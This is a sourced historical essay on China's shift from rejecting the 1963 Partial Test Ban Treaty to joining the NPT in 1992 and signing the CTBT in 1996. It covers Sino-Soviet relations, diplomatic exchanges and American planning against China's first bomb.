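# China and nuclear arms control: from rejecting the 1963 test ban to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signing the CTBT in 1996

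## The three treaties and what each asked of China

For most of the Cold War, the People's Republic of China stayed out of the agreements that limited the testing, spread and number of nuclear weapons, and spoke against them. In 1963 the Chinese government called the new Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) a fraud that protected a nuclear monopoly, meaning a few powers' exclusive hold on the weapons and the political control this gave them. It later said much the same of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. According to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty*, an article from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, China in the 1970s saw the NPT as a Soviet and American conspiracy to keep the bomb from everyone else.

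China had rejected limits on nuclear weapons on principle, but it joined the NPT in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in 1996. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (2011) describes the NPT as the "cornerstone" of the international non-proliferation regime. China came to accept many of these limits partly because the three treaties would have required it to give up quite different things.

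The change was also incomplete, because the People's Republic never joined the PTBT. The treaty is not among the ten nuclear entries in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008), the earliest of which is a protocol to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone that China signed in August 1973. Some official tables suggest otherwise because two governments claimed to be China. According to the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), the Republic of China, which had governed from Taipei since losing the civil war in 1949, signed the PTBT on 23 August 1963 and ratified it on 18 May 1964. *China*, a country page from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), gives the latter date as China's ratification, but this was Taipei's ratification and did not bind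 Beijing.

### Signing, ratifying and acceding

A government can join a treaty in two ways. If it acts while the treaty is open for signature, it signs first and ratifies later. By signing, it declares that it intends to join. General treaty law then obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it is not yet bound by the full terms. Ratification is its formal consent to be bound, usually given after domestic approval. A government that joins later does so by accession, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Membership* (2015) defines as "becoming party to the agreement after it has already entered into force". Accession needs no earlier signature and has the same legal effect as ratification.

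China acceded to the NPT and is a full party to it. It signed the CTBT and has not ratified it.

Both the PTBT and the NPT name the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union as depositaries, which receive the formal papers. Sources therefore differ slightly on when China joined the NPT. An American government list, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) States Parties* (2009), dates China's accession to 9 March 1992, while *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which lists only actions at Washington, gives 17 March, the date of the deposit there.

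### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The PTBT bans nuclear explosions, whether for weapons or for peaceful purposes, in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It allows underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris leaves the territory of the state that conducts them. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* traces the negotiations back to May 1955, when five governments, not including China, took up the question in a UN subcommittee. The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union agreed on the final text in Moscow in ten days in July 1963. The treaty entered into force on 10 October of that year and has no end date, and most of the world's countries are parties to it.

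The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests because the Western powers and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Instruments of the time could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western powers wanted inspectors on the ground. The Soviet Union would accept no more than three visits a year. The United States eventually reduced its demand to seven, but the talks stalled. In July 1963 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed a ban that left out underground tests and covered only the places where each side could already monitor the other's tests. This was workable for states with long experience of testing, which could continue underground.

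In 1963 China had not yet tested a nuclear weapon. The test ban would have allowed it to build one and test it underground, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which drafted the treaty, had not held their own first tests underground. A country testing that way for the first time would have had to dig a site and contain the debris before it knew whether its design worked. China held its first test in the open air in October 1964, one year after the treaty entered into force. The test would have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

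Article I(2) of the 1963 test ban also forbids members to cause, encourage or take part in a banned explosion anywhere. After October 1963, therefore, the Soviet Union could not lawfully have helped its Chinese ally with a test in the atmosphere, even though China had not signed the treaty.

The PTBT also gave a veto over amendments to the three "Original Parties" that wrote it, but not to later members, as China would have been. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three Original Parties. In 1988 six countries, including Mexico and Indonesia, proposed extending the ban to underground tests. When the members met in January 1991 to consider the proposal, the United States made clear that it would block the change, according to the U.S. Department of State.

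### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. The United States and the Soviet Union again did most of the drafting. They submitted a draft on 24 August 1967 as co-chairmen of a disarmament committee in Geneva, according to an American diplomatic message from that month that the National Security Archive in Washington has put online. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

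The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Article IX(3), in the text of UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries meet this definition: the United States, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France and China. China first tested a little over two years before the cutoff. A country that first tested in 1967 or later can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which means giving up its weapons.

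The treaty places most of the burden on members without nuclear weapons. They promise not to make or acquire any (Article II), and they must accept safeguards (Article III), which are the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into bombs. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to hand over weapons or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them (Article I). No member of either group may export nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce or process it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

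Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline or numerical targets, but nothing in the treaty gives the five recognized nuclear-weapon states a right to keep their weapons permanently.

The NPT limited what China could sell or give away. It did not cap the number of Chinese warheads or missiles, restrict Chinese testing or require inspections on Chinese soil. According to the Foreign Ministry's account of its non-proliferation policy, China joined the IAEA in 1984 and voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear facilities under safeguards. The voluntary safeguards agreement entered into force on 18 September 1989, more than two years before China joined the NPT (IAEA, 2026).

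The NPT also offered China a higher status than the PTBT had. Article VIII gives every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty a veto over amendments, so China gained the same blocking power as the United States when it joined in 1992. Both treaties let a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, which makes joining less risky for any government unsure of its future security.

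### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty

The CTBT bans the underground tests that the PTBT had allowed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, it bars nuclear explosions for both military and civilian purposes. Negotiations began in Geneva in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body that decides by consensus. China was a member, so it could take part in negotiating this treaty, whereas the earlier ones had been presented to it as finished texts. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), an article from an international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, reports that the talks closed on 9 August 1996 without unanimity and that the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by vote on 10 September. China signed on 24 September, the day the treaty opened for signature.

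The CTBT is still not in force because it cannot take effect until every state listed in its second annex has ratified it. By July 2026 it had 179 ratifications, the latest from Tonga, according to the treaty organisation's announcement in LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington, names eight listed states that have never ratified it, including China and the United States. Russia became the ninth listed state without a ratification in place when it withdrew its own in November 2023.

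The CTBT required China to end explosive nuclear tests, which it had been conducting for 32 years. A state that stops testing can still build more warheads of designs it trusts, put them on new missiles, and study them by computer and in laboratories, but it loses the surest way to prove that a new design works. This is a real loss, and a greater one for a country that has conducted fewer tests, but it is very different from being barred from testing before the first explosion.

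### Status and recognition

Explanations of China's change of course often use two ideas that are easy to confuse, status and recognition. Status is a state's rank in the eyes of other states, such as China's place among the five nuclear-weapon states of the NPT. Recognition is other states' acceptance, in law or in practice, of a government's legitimacy and of its state's rank. For example, the United States recognised Beijing as the sole legal government of China from 1 January 1979. Until then it had recognised Taipei, which also held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971.

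When the NPT opened for signature, the United States still recognized Taipei rather than Beijing as the government of China, but only Beijing met the treaty's test for a nuclear-weapon state, having exploded a nuclear device before the drafting was finished. Taipei had never exploded one, and the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2013) lists IAEA safeguards agreements for Taiwan. Taipei signed the treaty in the name of China on the day it opened and ratified it on 27 January 1970. When Beijing acceded in 1992, its instrument of accession called Taipei's signature and ratification "illegal and null and void".

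Beijing could probably have joined the PTBT through Moscow had it wanted to, so lack of recognition does not fully explain its absence. The treaty was open to all states, and a government could deposit its papers in any of the three capitals. East Germany is on the State Department's overall list of parties but absent from both the British list, *UK Depositary Status List*, and the American one, *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, which suggests that it deposited only in Moscow. Governments that feared giving legitimacy to a rival said so in writing. South Korea declared that its ratification implied no recognition of any regime it did not already recognise, and Egypt and Kuwait made similar statements about Israel. Britain announced on 27 August 1963 that a regime's signature could not bring about its recognition by any other state.

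The argument from recognition has limits, because a fully recognized state could also see these treaties as bargains among other countries. France held a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and had no rival government to contend with, yet it also refused the PTBT, arguing that its tests would go on until the powers agreed on nuclear disarmament. It acceded to the NPT in August 1992, five months after China.

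The main dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1955 | Five governments begin test-ban talks in a UN subcommittee, without China |
| 5 August 1963 | The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union sign the PTBT, which Beijing rejects as a fraud |
| 23 August 1963 | Taipei signs the PTBT in the name of China |
| 16 October 1964 | The People's Republic explodes its first nuclear device |
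| 1 January 1967 | Cut-off date for nuclear-weapon states under the NPT |
| 1 July 1968 | The NPT opens for signature; Taipei signs and Beijing stays out |
| October 1971 | China's seat at the United Nations passes from Taipei to Beijing |
| August 1973 | China signs a protocol to the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone |
| 1 January 1979 | The United States recognises Beijing as the sole legal government of China |
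| 1 January 1984 | China becomes a member of the IAEA |
| 9 March 1992 | China accedes to the NPT as a nuclear-weapon state |
| 24 September 1996 | China signs the CTBT |

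## 1963: why China called the test ban a fraud

### The bomb programme and the end of Soviet aid

China had been working on a nuclear weapon for eight years when the three powers agreed on the PTBT. Mao Zedong, the chairman of the Communist Party, had called the atomic bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, but he also wanted one. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, traces his resolve partly to a visit to Moscow in early 1950. Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet nuclear test and indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China too, but Mao left more determined not to depend on them. In October 1954 he asked Khrushchev for help with a bomb. Khrushchev replied that China should spend its money on its economy, since it already had Soviet protection, and offered a small research reactor.

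China was by then in the first Taiwan Strait crisis. On 3 September 1954 its artillery had begun shelling Jinmen, an island just off the mainland held by the Nationalist government in Taipei. The United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack. On 15 January 1955, while the crisis continued, an enlarged meeting of the party's Secretariat approved a nuclear weapons programme, code-named 02. Mao told the meeting that China would succeed with Soviet help and could succeed without it. The American threats made the programme urgent, but they cannot have been Mao's only reason for wanting nuclear weapons, because he had raised the subject with Khrushchev before.

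Officially, the Soviet aid that followed was for peaceful research. Soviet geologists helped to look for uranium, Soviet engineers worked on a reactor and a particle accelerator outside Beijing, and Chinese physicists trained at a joint institute in Dubna, near Moscow. Khrushchev did not agree to help with the weapons themselves until 1957. That June he had survived a challenge to his leadership, and Mao had promptly supported him. Shen and Xia regard the agreement the two governments signed on 15 October as something Khrushchev gave in return for that support. It covered missiles and a complete nuclear industry, and the Soviet Union promised a model of an atomic bomb for teaching.

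The Soviet Union never delivered the sample bomb. In a letter dated 20 June 1959, the Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union (1959) told the Chinese leaders that it would not hand over the bomb or its design data for the time being. The Soviet Union was negotiating a test ban with the United States and Britain in Geneva and expected a summit meeting soon. The Committee argued that Western governments might wreck these efforts if they learned of the transfer, and that if the negotiators did reach a ban, a Chinese test could give the West grounds to abandon it. Soviet experts would meanwhile keep helping China produce fissile material, the uranium or plutonium for a bomb. This was expected to take at least two years, after which the two parties could decide what to do. The Committee also promised that Soviet nuclear weapons would protect the whole socialist camp in a war.

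Beijing described the same event more harshly. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (The China Quarterly, 1965) quotes a Chinese government statement of 15 August 1963 saying that Moscow "unilaterally tore up" the 1957 agreement. The statement also accused the Soviet Union of plotting with the Americans against China since 1959. By this account, Khrushchev ended Soviet help with the Chinese bomb to get his talks with Washington.

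The letter supports much of this charge, because the Soviet leaders gave the Geneva talks as their reason. But "tore up" is an exaggeration, since the letter postponed one part of the aid and continued another. Khrushchev may also have had a different motive. According to Shen and Xia, he lost confidence in Mao in the summer of 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again without consulting him, and came to fear that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons responsibly. China then failed to give Moscow a captured American missile that Soviet engineers wanted to study. By 1959 Khrushchev was secure at home and needed Mao less. The test-ban talks could have been a respectable excuse for a decision he wanted to make anyway.

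Whatever the motive, the result for China was the same. The last Soviet nuclear advisers left in August 1960, many projects stalled for lack of equipment and expertise, and Chinese leaders had seen the Soviet Union put a test ban ahead of China's bomb. A confidential report for India's foreign ministry, *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha 1964), describes a series of memoranda in which China later warned the Soviet government not to accept obligations on China's behalf.

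### The statement of 31 July

A Chinese Communist Party delegation went to Moscow on 5 July 1963 to discuss the party's quarrel with the Soviet Communist Party. The talks collapsed on 20 July. Five days later, the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT) there with the United States and Britain. The Chinese government published a statement on 31 July calling the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". Taiwan Review's *News from the Mainland* (1963) quoted the statement at length, although the magazine was hostile to Beijing and called its position "haughty and irrational".

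The treaty still allowed its members to test underground and to build, stockpile and use nuclear weapons. The Chinese government argued that by ending tests without prohibiting the weapons themselves, the treaty made all of this legal. The three powers would therefore give up little, while a country still without the bomb would give up the open-air tests with which the three had begun. The government concluded that the three were trying to "consolidate their nuclear monopoly" and to tie the hands of countries under nuclear threat. It argued that the treaty would make nuclear war more likely by leaving those countries without the means to defend themselves. It therefore considered it a fraud to present the treaty as a step towards peace.

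China took some of its evidence from Kennedy, who had defended the treaty in a speech to the nation on 26 July, partly by assuring Americans that it would not weaken the United States. Three days later a Chinese broadcast, reported in N.Z. Press Association's *Nuclear Blackmail*, cited the speech as proof that the treaty would preserve American nuclear strength and allow the United States to go on threatening others.

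The Chinese government described the treaty's gaps correctly, and the treaty did put a country about to hold its first test at a disadvantage. But few countries were in that position: more than 90 states had signed by late September, and most had no bomb programme to give up. The treaty also bound only the states that joined it, so China could remain free to test by staying out.

The claim about the danger of war is harder to defend. American weapons threatened China no more after the treaty than before it. The treaty could make China less safe only by delaying a Chinese bomb, and only if that bomb would have deterred an attack. The Chinese government was therefore assuming that nuclear weapons would make China safer, even though the same statement called on all countries to destroy them.

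### The counter-proposal

On 2 August the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, sent the heads of all governments a letter that set out China's alternative in full. It appeared a week later in Peking Review (1963), an English-language weekly from Beijing. All countries would declare that they would not use, export, import, make, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them, and close the establishments that developed them. A conference of all the world's heads of government would discuss how to get there. Four measures would come first:

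- All states would dismantle their military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad.
- Nuclear-weapon-free zones would cover Central Europe, Africa, Latin America, and an Asian and Pacific region that included the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
- No state would export or import nuclear weapons or the technical data for making them.
- All nuclear tests would stop, including underground tests.

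China asked far more of the other powers than of itself. The first measure would mainly have affected the United States, which had bases all around China. A nuclear-weapon-free zone that included the United States and the Soviet Union would, if taken literally, have disarmed the two largest nuclear powers as a preliminary step. The export ban would have outlawed the transfer China had requested in 1959, but China no longer had a supplier to lose. Only the last measure would have greatly affected China, by ending its nuclear programme before the first test.

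The letter did not provide for inspection, even though disagreement over inspection had kept underground tests out of the PTBT. The omission makes it hard to read the proposal as a plan for negotiation.

Sinha thought the whole campaign was tactical. China had called for a "peace zone" in Asia and Africa in February 1958, extended it to East Asia and the Pacific in April 1959, and included the United States by August 1960. In none of these appeals did China promise to give up its own weapons. According to the Indian report, Beijing wanted to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea while China had no deterrent, turn world opinion against American armament, and please Asian governments that favoured disarmament. It gave the zone little publicity at home, where the idea might have undermined the decision to build a bomb. On this view, China used its July 1963 proposal to try to defeat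 the PTBT and to prepare a public excuse for a Chinese weapon.

The record mostly supports Sinha's account, although India had fought a border war with China in 1962 and had no reason to be generous. In May 1958 the Chinese foreign minister, Chen Yi, told German correspondents in Beijing that China would make atomic bombs. Sinha writes that Chen also supported a suspension of nuclear tests in an interview with West German correspondents that month. After its first nuclear explosion, the Chinese Government (1964) did use the proposal for complete prohibition as an excuse, declaring that it would have needed no bomb if such a prohibition had come about.

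China may have been willing to accept the bargain even though it used the proposal tactically. A world without nuclear weapons would have suited a country with a very large army and no bomb, and China risked nothing by offering terms it expected the others to reject. China also kept the proposal as its position. *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, a page on the Chinese Foreign Ministry's website, repeats all the proposal's points but omits the charge of fraud.

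### Wang in Warsaw, Chen and Zhou in Beijing

The United States did not recognise the People's Republic, so the two governments spoke through their ambassadors in Poland. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) records their meeting of 7 August, which lasted three hours and 35 minutes, the longest for over four years. Washington had instructed its ambassador, John Cabot, to urge China to reconsider. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, repeated China's public case against the treaty almost point for point. Cabot noted that Wang spoke "at times more emotionally than he has for some time".

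Wang emphasised rank more than the public proposal had. He asked how a few powers could take questions of human destiny into their own hands, and said that no major international question could be settled without China. He also objected to Kennedy's speech of 26 July, which had warned of nuclear weapons spreading to countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". Wang called this the tone of a "world overlord". Kennedy had not named China in that passage, but on 1 August he had told a press conference that a nuclear-armed China under a government "determined on war" could create the most dangerous situation since 1945. Wang therefore had good reason to think that China was among the countries Kennedy had in mind.

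Wang said China was threatened by the fortifications on Guam, the American units with nuclear weapons in Korea and Taiwan, and the aircraft, carriers and submarines that covered its eastern and southern flanks. He then produced a draft joint announcement under which the two governments would propose the Asian and Pacific zone and the United States would withdraw its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. If Washington had agreed, it would have removed its nearest forces and become an equal sponsor of the proposal with a government it did not recognise. Cabot answered that general disarmament was impossible without verification and defended the PTBT as a first step.

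Five days later in Beijing, Chen Yi and Zhou Enlai discussed the treaty with Pakistan's ambassador, Raza. Pakistan was an American ally that had grown close to China through their shared hostility to India. In the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), Chen says, "China cannot sign it because this treaty is targeted against us." He hoped that Pakistan would also stay out, but accepted that it might have to sign with conditions. Raza explained that refusing would cause legal and technical difficulties, so Pakistan would sign and announce that the treaty would be worthless unless a ban on underground tests and the destruction of all nuclear weapons followed.

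Chen told Raza that allowing underground testing would establish "a nuclear and political monopoly", chiefly an American and Soviet one. He meant that the two powers would use their weapons to decide other countries' affairs. He also feared that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India. Zhou's public letter did not mention this danger, and Chen may have stressed it because Raza was certain to share his fear.

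Chinese officials made the same complaint about monopoly in public, in Warsaw and to Pakistan, and comparing these statements reveals no hidden doctrine. Even Chen's blunt claim that the treaty was aimed at China was public within days. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge* describes a mid-August broadcast from Beijing that called the treaty an attempt "to bind China hand and foot". An American spokesman denied any collusion and said that Washington and Moscow had no specific agreement to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, though he confirmed that preventing it was American policy.

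Chinese officials were less consistent about the spread of nuclear weapons. Wang told Cabot that the people of the world wanted to prevent nuclear war, not proliferation. The following week, Chen told Raza that their governments should press for a ban on proliferation, probably with India in mind. China seems to have objected to other countries' nuclear weapons programs case by case, while rejecting any general rule that would have stopped its own.

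Zhou also contradicted what China was saying about its ally. The Chinese government publicly accused Moscow of betrayal and argued that socialist countries could not depend on the nuclear power of just one of them. But Zhou told Raza that if the United States attacked China, the Sino-Soviet alliance treaty would come into effect, whatever Khrushchev wanted. Zhou may have wanted to look well protected in front of an ambassador with friends in Washington, but he had not entirely given up on the Soviet guarantee.

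Beijing gained another argument against the PTBT when Taiwan's Nationalist government signed it on 23 August. At the end of the month, the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, wrote that China would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap if it had signed too. The editorial, quoted in *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests*, referred to "untold humiliation". Beijing had already rejected the treaty more than three weeks before Taipei signed, so this was not its original reason. The Soviet government replied that it had warned Washington during the talks that it would accept no signature for China except Beijing's.

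### The Soviet replies

Moscow answered the Chinese attacks in statements of 3 August, 21 August and 21 September. In the 21 August statement, summarised in N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, the Soviet government told the Chinese that they could abuse the Soviet Union only because Soviet power kept them safe, and that two or three bombs would exhaust China's economy without solving its problem. A month later the Soviet government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) added that Soviet weapons could wipe out any state or coalition that attacked a socialist country. It cited Mao's remark of September 1958 that China need not produce such costly weapons when the Soviet Union already had them.

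The quotation was less damaging than it looked, because by September 1958 Mao had been running a weapons programme for more than three years with Soviet help. The point about protection was more serious, since China was allied with a nuclear power and Zhou still claimed the benefits of that alliance in private. But the Soviet Union controlled the weapons and could decide when China's quarrels were worth a war. Khrushchev had disapproved of how China handled the quarrel over Jinmen in 1958, and his government was now publicly reminding the Chinese how much they owed him. A Chinese spokesman had already complained on 15 August that Soviet talk of other socialist countries' dependence sounded "chauvinistic". The dispute with Moscow gave China a sound security reason to want its own bomb, but it did not show that the PTBT was a fraud.

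The Soviet government conceded most of China's facts about the treaty. It agreed that the United States could still test underground and enlarge its stockpile, but replied that the Americans had been free to do so before. This refutes the charge that the PTBT "legalised" nuclear weapons, because a treaty that does not mention production gives no new permission to produce. The Soviet government also pointed out that it kept the same freedoms itself. That effectively answered the suspicion that Khrushchev had surrendered to Washington, but it offered nothing to a country that, like China, did not yet have nuclear weapons.

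The September statement also argued that every member accepted identical obligations and that none gained a military advantage. The treaty's wording is nearly the same for all members, apart from the veto over amendments, but its effect depended on how far a country's nuclear program had already advanced. In reply to China's claim that America led in underground testing, the Soviet government said that the core of its own deterrent did not consist of the types of weapon that underground tests improve. It was presumably referring to the very large bombs it had tested in the atmosphere before the ban. China had conducted no such tests, so the Soviet explanation supports China's complaint about inequality.

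Moscow had better arguments about the value of a partial agreement. The treaty would stop most of the radioactive fallout from testing, which the September statement said endangered hundreds of thousands of people with every new series of tests. Neither Zhou's letter nor the record of Wang's remarks in Warsaw mentions fallout. The Soviet government also pointed out that Mao had signed a communist manifesto in 1957 that demanded an end to nuclear testing "as a first step", and that the Chinese party had supported a similar declaration in 1960. China could answer that those texts referred to tests in general, not to tests in three places. But it could not easily object to first steps as such, since its own proposal of July 1963 listed four.

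It took decades to see how good a first step the PTBT was. Fallout declined, but the nuclear powers kept testing underground, and governments did not open a treaty against all tests for signature until 1996. Beijing was right to doubt that the partial ban would soon lead to a complete one, even if it was wrong to conclude that the ban had no value.

The Soviet government's remaining argument was that if Moscow armed China with nuclear weapons, the United States would feel free to arm West Germany and Japan, and the danger of war would grow with each new nuclear state. China claimed the right to a bomb as a country under threat, but other countries could claim the same right, including India, which Chen Yi worried about. Chinese officials never addressed this problem in that summer's exchanges. According to the Soviet government, Beijing retreated on 1 September from demanding the destruction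 of all nuclear weapons to demanding a ban on their use, modelled on the ban on poison gas.

### Chen Yi and the first-class powers

According to Sinha, Chen Yi told visiting Japanese journalists on 28 October 1963 that nuclear weapons "are a mark of a first-class power" and that tests were necessary for China's prestige. *Bomb for China* (1963), a report in the NewZealand newspaper the Press that relied on the Japanese news agency Kyodo, instead has Chen saying that without nuclear power China would remain a second- or third-class nation. TIME's *Red China* has nearly the same words. The phrase "first-class power" may therefore owe something to translation, but all three accounts agree that Chen tied nuclear weapons to rank.

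Chen was also answering a Soviet taunt. Khrushchev had warned that a country which built a bomb it could not afford might lose its trousers, and Chen replied that China must have modern weapons even if it had to go without trousers. He had reason to sound defiant, because in the same interview he admitted that China's weak industry had delayed the programme.

Even so, the remark agrees with Wang's statement in Warsaw that no major question in the world could be settled without China, and with Chen's complaint to Raza about a political monopoly. Security explains why China wanted a deterrent against the United States and did not trust the Soviet one, but not why a minister would call the tests themselves necessary for prestige. For Chen, a treaty that kept China from testing would have denied it a place among the leading powers as well as a means of defence. He told the journalists that China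 would need "several years" to test its first bomb, but it did so in less than one.

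## 1963 to 1964: American efforts to stop the Chinese bomb, and the first test

Chen Yi was guessing at American intentions when he told Pakistan's ambassador in August 1963 that the PTBT was aimed at China, but he guessed well. According to American records declassified since then, President Kennedy hoped the treaty would stop or slow the Chinese bomb, and he asked the Soviet Union about joint action against it. After Moscow declined, his officials planned attacks without Soviet help. But the treaty also had other purposes, some of which predated Kennedy's worry about China.

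### What Kennedy wanted from the test ban

*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces Kennedy's policy through these records. On 10 January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that the president considered the prospect of a nuclear China "intolerable". On 22 January Kennedy told the National Security Council, his senior advisers on foreign and military policy, that "our primary purpose" in the treaty talks was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. He expected China to be America's main opponent from the late 1960s onward.

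A second record of the same meeting is milder. *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by Gen. Taylor, January 22* (Taylor, 1963) describes a 40-minute monologue that covered Cuba, de Gaulle, the gold reserves and the budget, with one short passage on the test ban. Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Kennedy merely hoped a ban "might act as a restraint on the Chinese", so the words "primary purpose" may overstate Kennedy's focus on China. But Taylor also noted Kennedy's view that a ban might be worthwhile if it could restrain China, and that the ban would end if China began testing. In both versions Kennedy judged the treaty largely by its effect on China.

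The next day Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, wrote to Kennedy that Washington and Moscow together "could compel China to stop nuclear development" by threatening to destroy its facilities. In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs how to persuade or force China to sign a test ban. They replied on 29 April with a list of measures that included propaganda, trade and food aid, sabotage by Chinese Nationalists, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target.

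The Chiefs did not recommend most of this. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum, called overt force "unrealistic", because a government forced to sign might not keep its word. An American attack could also bring retaliation and would be hard to justify abroad. The Chiefs thought force would work much better with Soviet help or consent, but doubted Moscow would give either.

### The approach to Khrushchev

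Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch on 17 May. Dobrynin would not discuss China and complained instead about the multilateral force, an American plan for a NATO missile fleet that would give West Germany a share in decisions on nuclear weapons. In June a Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drafted a paper that began with Soviet persuasion of China and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes.

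At a White House meeting on 21 June, William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, said that if the United States and the Soviet Union could agree, the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his diary. The official edition of American diplomatic documents omitted it, according to *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), a post on Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up the multilateral force in return for Soviet co-operation, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected.

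Harriman reached Moscow on 14 July to negotiate the treaty. The next day Kennedy instructed him to find out whether Khrushchev would be willing "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action" to limit or prevent a Chinese bomb. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and jokingly suggested that Harriman go to Peking if he could get a visa. In a later conversation Khrushchev said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb, because those without such weapons shouted the loudest.

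At the first meeting, Harriman also told Khrushchev that Washington believed no country could acquire a nuclear capability without testing in the atmosphere. If that was true, the treaty would stop new countries from developing the bomb while the existing nuclear powers continued testing underground, much as the Chinese government argued in public two weeks later. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), however, some of Kennedy's advisers recognised that a country could develop a bomb through underground tests, but thought the ban "worth a try".

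Khrushchev had several reasons to refuse. The Chinese party delegation was in Moscow when Harriman arrived, and Burr and Richelson think Khrushchev could not have discussed action against another socialist state without risking his standing among communists. He also seemed less worried than Kennedy about a Chinese bomb. In an intelligence memorandum for Rusk, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, Hughes (1963) judged that Moscow thought China was years from having a significant nuclear force and hoped relations would improve after Mao. In private talks that summer, Khrushchev proposed instead that the United States leave Taiwan, recognise the Beijing government and admit it to the United Nations before it had nuclear weapons.

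Khrushchev may still have wanted to use the treaty against China. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev meant to sign up as many countries as possible and leave China isolated. Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper Pravda, had told Harriman that pressure from "all 130 countries", especially those in Africa, would be extremely great. Harriman called his own theory "nebulous", but Hughes came to a similar conclusion in September. He wrote that although the treaty did not slow the Chinese programme, it placed "some onus" on Beijing for pursuing it.

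The American and Soviet governments both wanted to put China under pressure, as China believed, but it was mistaken in thinking that they had agreed to act together against its nuclear programme. Washington had proposed joint action and Moscow had declined. When an American spokesman denied collusion that August, he did not mention the proposal.

### Planning without Moscow

On 31 July, the day China called the treaty a fraud, William Bundy, a senior Pentagon official and McGeorge Bundy's brother, asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear plants with conventional weapons. The Chiefs finished the plan in mid-December. It required so many bombing flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. Burr and Richelson believe the Chiefs' superiors disregarded the suggestion.

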